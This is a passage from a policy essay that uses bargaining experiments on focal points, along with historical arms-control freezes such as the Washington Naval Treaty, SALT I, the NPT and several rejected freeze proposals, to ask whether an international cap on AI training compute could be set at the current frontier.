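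Hiding the other player's payoffs didn't help players coordinate. In the third row, players knew which disc they preferred but not whether the other player wanted it too. Their own preference was no use for coordinating because the other player couldn't see it. Even so, about two-thirds of those who claimed a single disc took the one worth more to them. The cue worked better when players didn't know their own payoffs either, but not as well as when there was no conflict. The pattern held in games with a much larger gap between the two values.

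Governments discussing a compute cap would probably be closest to the third row. Each would know more about its own interests than about the other's, and would act on that knowledge. They might be nearer the fourth row if they were unsure how a ceiling would affect them, for example if they couldn't predict how much algorithmic progress would make up for a limit on FLOP. That uncertainty would be a reason to negotiate early, before companies and ministries had worked out which number suited them.

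For a compute cap, the most important finding from these experiments is that focal points weaken when the parties see clearly who gains from them. Each government could work out whom a cap at the current frontier would favour, and could do the same for 10^26 or 10^27. The finding therefore doesn't favour a round number over the frontier, but it makes any number less likely to settle the dispute just by standing out.

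More people choose a conspicuous option if it also pays both players the same. In one experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, people chose among three options that paid the two players 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 9. Sixty-nine per cent chose the equal one. When the third option paid 9 and 8 instead, it was still the odd one out, but only 5.6 per cent chose it.

### Bargainers who can talk

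Unlike diplomats, these players could not communicate. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) let players on the same kind of grid bargain for 90 seconds. Each could see the other's claims as they changed, and they reached a deal when both ticked a box to accept. Schelling had argued that cues would still matter under a deadline, because players have no time to reply at the last moment and so must choose without communicating.

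When players could communicate, they usually divided all the money as equally as the discs allowed, whether or not the layout suggested that division. The layout mattered mainly when an equal split was impossible, when it influenced who got the larger share.

The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes one such game, in which the players had only a few pounds at stake. Discs worth £2 and £4 lay near the left-hand player, and discs worth £4 and £1 lay near the right-hand player. Over 72 matches, the left-hand player earned 10 per cent more on average. If every pair had taken the nearer discs, the difference would have been 20 per cent, so the layout had about half its possible effect. In many pairs, both players claimed the same valuable disc until one of them gave way just before time ran out.

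If governments behaved like these players, they would first look for ceilings that seemed fair to both sides, and the current frontier would then help them choose among those that seemed about equally fair. The frontier would play a smaller role than Schelling's river did, but it could still matter when several ceilings divide the gains almost equally, as in the worked example.

More than one division can seem fair. In experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues around 1980, two people bargained over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize. Suppose one prize is $20 and the other $5. Splitting the tickets 50–50 looks equal, but so does giving 20 to the first player and 80 to the second, since each can then expect to win $4. When players knew only their own prizes, many split the tickets equally. When both knew both prizes, they often moved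 towards equal expected winnings. According to Isoni and colleagues, the outcome depended on whether the player with the smaller prize knew how large the other one was.

A common ceiling is like the equal split of tickets, because everyone gets the same number. A rival might think the leader would profit much more from it, perhaps because the leader had more chips to run its finished models on. The rival could then object that the benefits were unequal and ask for a different ceiling or for more chips. A better-informed rival could make that case more easily.

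Communication can also favour whoever gets to speak. Cooper and colleagues (1993) studied a game in which each player wanted a different outcome, worth 600 points to that player and 200 to the other. Without any cue, pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 62 per cent when both knew that the first player had chosen first, even though the second couldn't see the choice, and to 96 per cent when the first player could send a non-binding message that the other couldn't answer. A leading state might hope for a similar advantage by naming its own training run as the limit before talks began, although its rival, unlike the second player in the experiment, could answer.

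### What people already hold

In the grid experiments, nobody had earned the nearer disc. But countries that have trained large models have spent money and effort on them, and may feel entitled to keep what they have achieved.

In an early experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1992), players' contributions varied by chance. Two people received four cards each from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces were worth £10 as a set, and the players had to divide the money by each writing down a demand. When each had contributed two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. When one had contributed three aces and the other one, about half the players on each side still demanded £5. A third of those with one ace demanded only £2.50, their proportional share, but just 12 per cent of those with three aces demanded £7.50. A further 24 per cent of those with three aces asked for £6, a compromise between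 an equal and a proportional split.

The number of aces changed what people asked for, but it didn't replace the equal split. If this carried over to a compute cap, a large lead in training compute would strengthen the leader's bargaining position without making an own-level freeze the obvious answer. Leaders might also be less modest in their demands than players whose advantage came from a shuffled deck.

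Gächter and Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, studied advantages that people had earned. The better performer in a general-knowledge quiz acquired a claim to a larger share of a pot of money. The pot then turned out to be too small to pay both claims in full, so the pair had to negotiate a new division. The old claims had no legal force, but they affected the players' opening offers, how readily they made concessions, how long they bargained and whether they agreed.

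A compute cap could create claims of this sort on both sides. The leader might feel it had earned the right to keep training at the scale it had reached, and the rival could argue that it had earned the right to catch up. Companies that had built data centres for larger runs might feel entitled to use them. Under a cap at the current frontier, their claims would be as impossible to satisfy as the ones in the experiment. The experiment is therefore evidence that past positions affect bargaining, but they can make it harder as well as easier to agree on a number.

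(In their own experiments, Isoni and colleagues deliberately avoided cues like the quiz, because people may follow those out of a sense of what others deserve. That makes it easier to isolate the effect of a focal point, but it also leaves out something that governments would care about.)

People also have a more general preference for leaving things as they are. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave people hypothetical decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some read a neutral list of investments. Others were told that much of the inheritance was already in one of them, and they were more likely to choose that investment than the first group. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar reluctance to change in real choices of health insurance and pension investments.

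Status quo bias is probably what people have in mind when they call a freeze natural, but it applies poorly to a compute cap, because training runs keep growing when governments do nothing. If officials are biased towards inaction, they may well avoid any cap. The bias also concerns one person's choice, and two governments with different status quos might each hold to their own.

### From students to governments

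Most of this evidence comes from students playing for small sums. Participants in the 2019 study of hidden payoffs earned £11.26 on average, including £5 for turning up. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether the amount mattered by repeating Crawford's games with payoffs a tenth as large and three times as large. Larger stakes made people follow the label more often when their interests agreed, but not when they conflicted. Nobody can extrapolate confidently from such small stakes to national security, but the result gives no reason to think that focal points become stronger as a conflict becomes more important.

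Governments decide through groups. Sitzia and Zheng (2019) had pairs of people decide together as a single player, and these pairs chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were close. This is limited evidence that focal points would influence governments, which involve many more people, some of whom may want the talks to fail.

People from different countries may also respond to different cues. Jackson and Xing (2014) gave players in the United States and India a choice between an equal outcome and two unequal ones, which had a higher total payoff but each favoured a different player. Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow a label that made an unequal outcome stand out, while Americans responded more strongly when the label favoured the equal one. American negotiators who see the current frontier as the obvious limit could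 therefore be wrong to assume that Chinese negotiators see it the same way.

In most of these experiments, two strangers made each decision once and got no feedback, whereas states have dealt with each other before and expect to do so again. *Bargaining over communal endowments after prior interaction* (2025) found that people who had already interacted were more likely to reason as a team when they later bargained. Earlier agreements can also have lasting effects on later ones. But the United States and China have a history of export controls and retaliation, and a good experience of working together in a laboratory is weak evidence of how that history would affect their negotiations.

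People in continuing relationships can also favour simple rules. In Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2017), *Real-Time Tacit Bargaining, Payoff Focality, and Coordination Complexity*, players who couldn't speak to each other claimed and released two assets over four minutes, while their earnings accumulated. In one game, each could earn 8 per period by keeping one asset throughout, or 10 by taking turns in the right proportions. Many pairs settled for 8. A ceiling at the largest run so far is a similarly simple rule. A limit that rises each year or varies by country might be better for everyone but harder to agree on. However, governments have much less need than these players to avoid complicated arrangements, because they can write a treaty.

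Laboratory players also have to choose from fixed options. Negotiators can make concessions on other issues in exchange for a higher or lower cap, or dispute which training runs count, so a conspicuous number may matter less to them.

Robert Sugden, who worked on several of the grid experiments, thinks focal points may nevertheless have affected relations between the superpowers. In an interview with the American Economic Association, he suggested that the United States stayed out of Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962, because they tacitly accepted each other's spheres of influence. This would be similar to players taking the discs on their own side. But both governments had strong military reasons to hold back, and would probably have done so even if spheres of influence were not focal points.

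## Arms-control agreements that fixed existing levels

Governments have sometimes agreed to freeze arms at the level they had reached, which is roughly what a cap at the current frontier would require. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this for battleships, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 for the number of recognised nuclear powers, and the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 for the launchers of long-range nuclear missiles. All three are successes, and governments refused other freezes, so these cases can't show how often such a proposal works. They do show how negotiators turned "the existing level" into a rule and what each side wanted in return.

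### Washington, 1922: stopping where the fleets stood

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning larger battleships. The United States invited the other two, along with France and Italy, to a conference in Washington. On the first day, 12 November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the delegates by naming the ships that each navy should scrap. "Preparation for offensive naval war will stop now," he said, as quoted in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

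*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) contains the American plan and the conference's opening speeches. Under the plan, the three main powers would abandon every capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) they were building, scrap many older ones and start no more for at least ten years. The United States offered to scrap 30 ships, including 15 unfinished ones on which it had already spent more than $330 million.

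Hughes started from existing strength for a reason close to Schelling's "If not here, where?" Every nation was free to compete and could find grounds for wanting more ships, so he saw no end to such claims. He also thought regulating the race was unworkable, because each building programme led to another.

Hughes still had to define existing strength, and he counted the work already done on unfinished ships, even though his plan would destroy them. According to a US State Department record, the naval experts largely agreed on the figures but disagreed about whether to count ships under construction. The United States was building about 618,000 tons of new ships and Japan less than half as much, so counting them reduced Japan's share. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, publicly asked for slightly more than 60 per cent of the others' tonnage. The State Department telegraphed the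 American ambassador in Tokyo, telling him to do his utmost to change the Japanese government's mind.

The powers settled on a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, which only approximated their existing fleets. The treaty (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) let the United States keep 18 ships totalling 500,650 tons, Britain 22 totalling 580,450 and Japan 10 totalling 301,320. Japan had almost exactly 60 per cent of the American tonnage. Britain began with 16 per cent more than the United States and would come down to the American level only as it replaced its old ships.

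Hughes had postponed setting limits for France and Italy because the war had distorted the size of their fleets. A country whose training runs were small because of export controls could likewise object that its current level was not a fair baseline.

### How one battleship changed the numbers

The Japanese navy had commissioned the battleship *Mutsu* on 24 October, 19 days before the conference opened, but Hughes listed her among the ships Japan would scrap as "launched", meaning afloat but unfinished. Japanese schoolchildren had helped to pay for her. According to a press report of 14 December in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, Kato pleaded to keep her because feeling in Japan was so strong.

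Keeping *Mutsu* would give Japan two battleships designed after the 1916 Battle of Jutland. The politician Austen Chamberlain later told the British Parliament that this upset the balance of the American scheme (Hansard, 1922). Because of *Mutsu*, the United States insisted on finishing two post-Jutland ships of its own, and Britain insisted on building two.

Navy General Board, a naval history website, describes how Hughes, Kato and the British delegate Arthur Balfour settled the matter in private meetings between 12 and 14 December. Balfour wanted two ships of a huge new design and offered to scrap older ones in exchange. Hughes held him to 35,000 tons each. The final treaty contained these exchanges:

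| Power | Kept or built | Scrapped in exchange | Tonnage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Mutsu* | *Settsu*, an older battleship | 301,320 |
| United States | Two ships already under construction | *North Dakota* and *Delaware* | 525,850 |
| British Empire | Two new ships | Four older battleships | 558,950 |

The navies thus ended up with five modern battleships that Hughes had meant to prevent. His plan would have eventually limited the American and British fleets to 500,000 tons each and the Japanese fleet to 300,000, but the treaty raised these totals to 525,000 and 315,000. The negotiators accepted this 5 per cent increase to preserve the ratio, which suggests they cared more about their relative positions than about any particular number. Negotiators setting a common ceiling on training compute would have no such ratio to preserve.

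The parties also had reason to make their existing strength look larger. According to Navy General Board, historians agree that Britain ordered four giant ships a few weeks before the conference purely as bargaining chips, and that the Treasury never intended to pay for them. Hughes's plan still counted them as 172,000 tons that Britain would give up. *The Naval Ratio* (Hokitika Guardian, 1921) reported that the United States launched the *West Virginia*, one of the ships it had offered to scrap, a week after his speech. Governments negotiating a compute cap would likewise have to decide how to treat a half-finished training run.

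### Limits on single ships, and what escaped

The ratio applied to whole fleets, but the treaty also limited individual ships, which is closer to a cap on training runs. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The newest American and Japanese battleships displaced between 32,000 and 34,000 tons and already had guns of about 16 inches. Britain kept the only ship over the limit, the 41,200-ton *Hood*.

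The four ships Britain had ordered would have displaced about 43,000 tons each. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922), called the new maximum a very substantial reduction from the ships navies had been planning. Five governments accepted a common ceiling close to the size of the largest existing ships and well below the trend in ship size, with an exception for the one ship that was already larger. This agreement is the closest precedent for a compute cap at the current frontier.

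The Washington Naval Treaty also limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, slightly more than Britain's largest modern cruisers had, but it did not restrict how many a navy could build. All five navies then built cruisers up to the size limit. Countries well below a compute cap might also treat it as a target.

The powers set limits far above existing levels for aircraft carriers, which were new. Hughes had proposed 80,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, but the treaty allowed each of them 135,000, more than any navy had. It classed all existing carriers as experimental, so navies could replace them at any age. The United States and Japan each converted two unfinished capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them.

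Hughes had also wanted limits on submarines, destroyers and the total tonnage of cruisers, but the powers could not agree on these. Britain refused to limit the ships it used against submarines as long as other navies could build submarines freely. The powers left aircraft unlimited because civilian aeroplanes were easy to adapt for war. Salmond pointed out that the treaty stopped the development of battleships but not of aircraft, the most formidable threat to them.

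### Why the naval freeze held, and why it ended

Japan accepted 60 per cent partly because the treaty also restricted American power in the western Pacific. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones on specified islands there. This also froze the status quo, but more simply, since each government only had to leave its bases as they were.

The treaty was to run until the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan, whose navy had long resented the ratio, gave notice in December 1934. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Britain later suggested renewing the rule on Pacific bases as a separate agreement. That rule lapsed too. Japan began designing the *Yamato* before the treaty expired and started building it in 1937. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit.

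Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly warns that developers could spend the last years of a fixed-term compute cap preparing to expand if they expected no renewal. He still recommends an initial fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit.

The freeze held for about 13 years, which is a long time for an arms-control agreement, but some of the restraint might have happened without it. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that arms control formalises decisions governments have already made at home, and that this treaty fitted the direction US politics had already taken. The British Treasury had not funded Britain's giant ships, which supports his view. By contrast, AI developers in 2026 were still pursuing larger training runs, so a compute cap would have to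 restrain people who wanted to continue.

### SALT I, 1972: counting launchers

Half a century later, the United States and the Soviet Union froze one part of their nuclear forces. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It covered launchers for long-range ballistic missiles (silos on land and tubes in submarines). Each side could count the other's launchers from satellites but couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried.

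The agreement banned new land-based launchers after 1 July 1972. It didn't state how many each side had, so the figures usually cited for them are American counts. For submarines, it limited each side to the launchers "operational and under construction" when the leaders signed. The two governments disagreed about how many submarines the Soviet Union was building, and negotiated a baseline of 740 launchers.

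| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, baseline | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Maximum submarine launchers, if older launchers were retired | 710 | 950 |
| Long-range bombers (not limited) | about 450 | about 150 |

The 1972 agreement froze each side at its own level, but it defined the existing level differently from the Washington treaty. In 1922 the powers scrapped nearly every unfinished ship, while in 1972 each side could finish the launchers it had begun. Even experienced negotiators with good information could therefore define the existing level in more than one way.

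The Soviet Union could keep 38 per cent more launchers than the United States. Nixon's government could accept this because the United States had more bombers, as well as aircraft based in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. It had also begun to deploy missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target, while the Soviet Union had not yet tested any. According to American estimates, the United States had about 5,700 strategic warheads in 1972 and the Soviet Union about 2,500.

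What would have happened without an agreement also mattered. The United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967 and had no programme that would produce more within five years, while the Soviet Union had added more than 200 land-based launchers a year in the late 1960s. A freeze therefore required the United States to give up little and limited how far ahead the Soviet Union could get. In exchange, the Soviet Union got a treaty limiting missile defences, which it had wanted more than a limit on missiles. The Interim Agreement also lasted only five years, so neither government accepted the unequal numbers permanently.

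### How warheads grew under the freeze

The agreement let both sides replace old missiles with better ones, and the United States used this to add warheads without adding launchers. It put new missiles with three warheads each into 550 silos that had held single-warhead missiles, which raised the number of warheads from 550 to 1,650. It also refitted 31 submarines, each with 16 tubes, to carry missiles with about ten warheads each, so the 496 tubes could hold nearly 5,000 warheads.

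The Soviet Union first tested missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads in 1973 and soon began to deploy them. By 1979, according to American estimates, the United States had about 9,200 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 5,000. While the launcher freeze held, the American total rose by more than half and the Soviet total doubled.

Algorithmic progress would have a similar effect under a compute cap. Finke expects AI development to continue even under a limit below the amount of compute developers commonly use.

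### From unequal numbers to an equal ceiling

The unequal figures were unpopular in the US Congress. Senator Henry Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted it 56 to 35, and Congress included it in the resolution approving the agreement in September 1972. American negotiators now had a public commitment of the sort Schelling described, which favored equal numbers.

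At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to an equal ceiling of 2,400 launchers and long-range bombers combined for each side. The United States had about 2,200 and the Soviet Union about 2,500, so the United States could build slightly more and the Soviet Union would have to give up a few. The ceiling was a round number between the two existing levels, closer to the Soviet one. Jackson criticised it as too high.

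Within this total, each side could put multiple warheads on 1,320 missiles. The United States had several hundred such missiles by then, and the Soviet Union had hardly begun to deploy them. The limit was close to the number the United States planned to build. As with aircraft carriers in 1922, the governments set the limit on a new and fast-growing weapon well above the existing level.

This is evidence against the current frontier as the natural place for a compute cap, because training runs have grown much faster than battleship fleets did. Negotiators might instead settle on a level that accommodates the leader's plans.

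The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated a successor. In 1979 they signed SALT II, which was based on the Vladivostok figures, but the US Senate never approved it.

### The SALT analogy for AI

Some people in the AI debate cite SALT as evidence that the trailing side will accept a freeze. A post on the forum LessWrong, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, argues that the Soviet Union was slightly behind in delivery systems when the talks began, and preferred a freeze that locked in a small American advantage to a race it might lose badly. The post suggests that Chinese AI companies might accept a coordinated slowdown for similar reasons.

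When President Lyndon Johnson proposed arms talks in 1967, the Soviet Union had little more than half as many land-based missile launchers as the United States. By the time the talks opened in November 1969, it had roughly caught up on land, though it was still behind in submarine launchers and bombers. It kept building during the negotiations and was ahead in missile launchers by the time it agreed to freeze them, so the agreement locked in a Soviet advantage in launchers.

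The Soviet Union was still behind in multiple-warhead missiles, but the agreement left it free to catch up. SALT suggests that a rival may accept a limit once it has drawn level in whatever the parties count, or if it can still catch up in other ways. The LessWrong post similarly says that Chinese firms would find a slowdown more attractive if it preserved their chance to catch up. That favours a common ceiling over freezing each party at its own level.

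Japan in 1922 is a better example of a trailing side accepting its position. If Japan and the United States had both finished the new ships in Hughes's list, Japan's tonnage would have fallen from about 60 per cent of the American total to about 53 per cent, leaving aside the old ships due for scrapping. Japan could also see that it would struggle to pay for a longer race. But it got restrictions on American bases and kept *Mutsu* in return, and it left the treaty system once it was no longer willing to accept second place. If China expected to fall further behind without a cap, it might accept a similar bargain, but it would probably ask for substantial concessions.

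### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a list closed by date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty froze the group of recognized nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries met this test: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had first tested a bomb in 1964. Any other country that joined had to do so as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promise not to acquire such weapons.

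The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested a bomb before 1 January 1967. That date had already passed when the United States and the Soviet Union presented matching drafts in August 1967, so no country could rush to test a bomb in time to qualify. It was also recent enough that the list of nuclear-weapon states was still accurate when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, because no other country had tested a bomb by then. A past date would work as well for a compute cap only if developers held off on larger training runs during the talks.

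The criterion was easy to apply because other countries could detect a nuclear explosion. Israel is widely believed to have assembled its first weapons in about 1967, but it had not openly tested one. If the criterion had been possession rather than an explosion, the parties would have had to decide what weapons Israel had and when it got them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear states, and the world total grew from about 38,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. The states that gave up the option of nuclear weapons received a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear states promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Many of the non-nuclear states had no plans to build a bomb, and some relied on American protection.

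Most of the countries that most wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but the treaty's cut-off date still excluded it from the recognised nuclear-weapon states. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate.

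Even so, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longer than either of the other freezes. It took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Nearly every country belongs to it, and it still recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states. A freeze that held each country to its own current level of training compute might likewise attract countries that have no ambition to train frontier models, but it would be unlikely to attract one that was trying to catch up.

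## Freeze proposals that were refused

Governments have rejected freezes as simple as the ones they accepted. In the clearest cases, the side that was ahead proposed a freeze at current levels, and the side that was behind refused because it would have had to stay behind. Most of these proposals would have held each side at its own level, so only some of the objections to them apply to a common ceiling on training compute.

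### Johnson's missile freeze, 1964

On 21 January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, and of the systems for defending against them. By Western estimates, the United States had about 830 long-range missiles on land that year and the Soviet Union about 200. The United States also had more than three times as many submarine missiles and heavy bombers.

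The timing suited the United States, which was finishing its build-up. A month earlier the budget director, Kermit Gordon, had suggested savings within a planned force of 950 Minuteman missiles. He acknowledged in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* that Congress and the public might resist a military budget that, for the first time, included no further strategic build-up.

American officials also protected their plan for a nuclear force that NATO members would operate jointly. According to the official history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), written around the end of Johnson's presidency and later declassified, they weren't worried about the force because they expected the freeze to take three or four years to negotiate, and the force might exist by then. A leader in training compute could make the same calculation about a run it had planned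 but not started.

The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, attacked the proposal in March. According to The Press' *Soviet Attack On Missile Freeze Plan* (1964), he called it an excuse to concentrate on medium-range and tactical weapons, which the freeze left out. He also complained that it would leave the huge existing stockpiles alone and wouldn't stop Britain from receiving American Polaris missiles. The Soviet Union also objected to the inspection plan that the United States presented in August. A Soviet speech to the UN General Assembly that December, recorded in the United Nations' *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, described the American offer as "control without disarmament" and argued that the inspecting side could study the other's defences and then do whatever suited it.

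None of these objections mentioned that the Soviet Union was behind. Its government had publicly denied this only two months before Johnson's offer, as The Press' *Russia Rejects U.S. Arms Lead* (1963) reported, so it could hardly object that a freeze would keep it behind. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the Soviet Union "was not willing to accept measures which preserved U.S. nuclear superiority". That is an American interpretation, and Tsarapkin hinted in private that something might be possible without the inspections. The two explanations overlap, because inspections are more dangerous for a country with few missiles. An enemy that learns where a country's missiles are has a better chance of destroying them all if there are 200 than if there are 800.

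Each side preferred limits that required it to give up little. In 1963 the United States informally suggested that the two countries each destroy 30 medium bombers a month for two years, when these aircraft were already becoming obsolete. The Soviet Union wanted to abolish all bombers, in which the United States had a large lead. *Bomber Disarmament* (1964), a journal article, argued that combining the freeze with the destruction of bombers would make the freeze more acceptable to the Soviet Union, which wanted to see some weapons physically removed.

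A British minister told Parliament in July that there had been no progress "because the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard, 1964). Johnson tried again in 1966. In his *Message to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee on Its Reconvening in Geneva* (The American Presidency Project), he offered to explore significant reductions if the two sides made progress on a freeze.

The Soviet Union did better by waiting. A freeze in 1964 would have left it with about 200 land-based missiles, roughly an eighth of the number SALT I later allowed. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) traces the later talks back to American soundings in January 1964, so the early contacts may have been useful even though the offer failed.

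### Brezhnev's moratorium, 1982

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was the one offering a freeze. It had deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit Western Europe from Soviet territory. In response, NATO decided in 1979 to put 572 American medium-range missiles in Europe, but the first would not arrive until late 1983. In early 1981, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Reagan* suggested that both sides halt new deployments in Europe and freeze "the existing level" of such weapons in quantity and quality.

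President Ronald Reagan replied in November with the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union gave up all its SS-20s (introduction to Reagan, 1981, in *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons*). On 16 March 1982 Brezhnev went ahead with a moratorium of his own. He said the Soviet Union would stop deploying medium-range nuclear weapons in its European territory to set a good example (reprinted in the East German party journal *Neuer Weg*, 1982).

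The White House rejected this the same day. Its statement (Reagan Library, 1982) said that the Soviet Union already had 300 SS-20s with 900 warheads, and that Brezhnev's proposal "seeks to legitimize Soviet superiority". The moratorium didn't apply east of the Ural Mountains, from which SS-20s could still reach Western Europe. It also depended on NATO not going ahead with preparations for its own missiles. A literal freeze on these missiles would have fixed the count at 900 Soviet warheads against none of the 572 that NATO planned.

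Soviet officials didn't accept that comparison. When Reagan said in 1981 that the Soviet Union was ahead in Europe by six to one, the Soviet news agency TASS replied that the two sides had about the same number of missiles and aircraft, and that the West had 50 per cent more warheads. Papers Past's *Soviets pour scorn on Reagan call* shows that TASS reached this result by counting 700 American aircraft and British and French forces. Both governments could say they wanted equality because they were counting different weapons, so agreeing to stop at "the existing level" would not have settled the dispute until they agreed on what to count.

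Western officials suspected that Brezhnev was mainly trying to influence public opinion in Western Europe, where many people opposed the American missiles. The Press' *West sees Soviet missile freeze as propaganda ploy* (1982) reported this suspicion, but also quoted an analyst who thought the Soviet Union might really want faster talks. An editorial, The Press' *Nuclear weapons move* (1982), said it was unclear whether Brezhnev was making an offer to negotiators, playing to Europeans or addressing Americans, and found Reagan's answer just as unclear. A simple freeze is a useful proposal for winning public support because voters can understand it, and a government that rejects it looks unreasonable. For the same reason, the other government may not take the offer seriously.

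Two months later, Brezhnev proposed freezing long-range weapons as soon as talks on them began. Talks on a compute cap would need a similar interim halt. The White House replied that "a freeze now would codify existing Soviet military advantages" and would take away the Soviet Union's reason to agree to large reductions (Reagan Library, 1982). So a government that thinks it is behind can find even a temporary halt unacceptable, because the other side might be happy to let the talks drag on.

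When the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks and ended its moratorium. In 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Zero was as simple a limit as the existing level, and it had the advantage of being equal for both sides.

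### The American freeze campaign

Meanwhile, a campaign in the United States was asking both countries to stop the arms race. The US Senate had already asked the president in 1970 to propose that both sides immediately suspend work on strategic weapons, according to a National Academies chapter on the freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, who ran a small research institute in Massachusetts, began circulating a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed to deliver them.

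Forsberg's proposed freeze was much wider than SALT I's, because she wanted to stop improvements as well as growth. Her supporters argued that a complete halt would be easier to check than a numerical limit, since a single new missile would be a violation and inspectors wouldn't have to count the rest. This is close to Schelling's point that "no gas" was easier to agree on than "some gas".

The campaign wanted to stop at once because it considered the two arsenals roughly equal. By common estimates, the United States had somewhat over 9,000 strategic warheads in 1982 and the Soviet Union somewhat over 7,000, but the Soviet Union had more missiles and much larger ones. Forsberg and her supporters thought these differences cancelled out, and that neither side could use its advantages because the other could still retaliate after an attack. But both sides were about to build more accurate missiles,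 which would make each more afraid of a surprise attack, and the campaign thought it better to stop before that happened.

The proposal was popular. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution in March 1982 that called on the two countries to decide "when and how" to achieve a verifiable freeze, and then to pursue reductions. Up to a million people demonstrated in New York that June. In November, voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that voted on them.

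A New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982 found that about seven in ten Americans favoured a freeze, but most opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger. People liked the existing level partly because they thought it left the two sides equal. They also liked another simple formula. In a Gallup poll of the period, more than three-quarters supported cutting both arsenals by half.

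The US House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982, 204 to 202. It passed another in May 1983, 278 to 149, but only after adding a provision to end the freeze if arms reductions didn't follow within a set time. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside the Kennedy–Hatfield freeze proposal. None of these resolutions could have forced the president to negotiate a freeze.

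Reagan told a meeting of evangelical Christians in March 1983 that "a freeze now would be a very dangerous fraud". He argued that it would reward the Soviet Union for its build-up, leave it no reason to accept the cuts he wanted, and keep the United States from replacing ageing weapons. He also said a freeze would not be quick to arrange, because negotiators would first have to settle which weapons it covered and how to verify it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, written by opponents of the freeze campaign, made a similar argument about incentives, saying that the Soviet Union would be unlikely to trade superior weapons for inferior American ones.

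Supporters answered that Reagan was exaggerating the Soviet lead. They pointed out that his own officials had told senators they would not exchange the American arsenal for the Soviet one. They also argued that a freeze would stop Soviet programmes as well as American ones, and that past attempts to build weapons as bargaining chips had usually ended with both sides keeping them. Their best example was the spread of multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s.

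Later events gave some support to Reagan's argument about incentives. The 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of missiles. In 1991 the two countries signed START I, the first treaty to reduce long-range weapons, which limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. According to PNND's *START I Treaty*, the Soviet Union also promised to eliminate 154 launchers for its largest missiles, 22 a year for seven years. A freeze in 1982 would not have achieved any of these cuts by itself. But Mikhail Gorbachev had since come to power with a struggling economy and different ideas about security, and he might have agreed to reductions from a frozen level too. Reagan's refusal also had a drawback, since the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until 1986.

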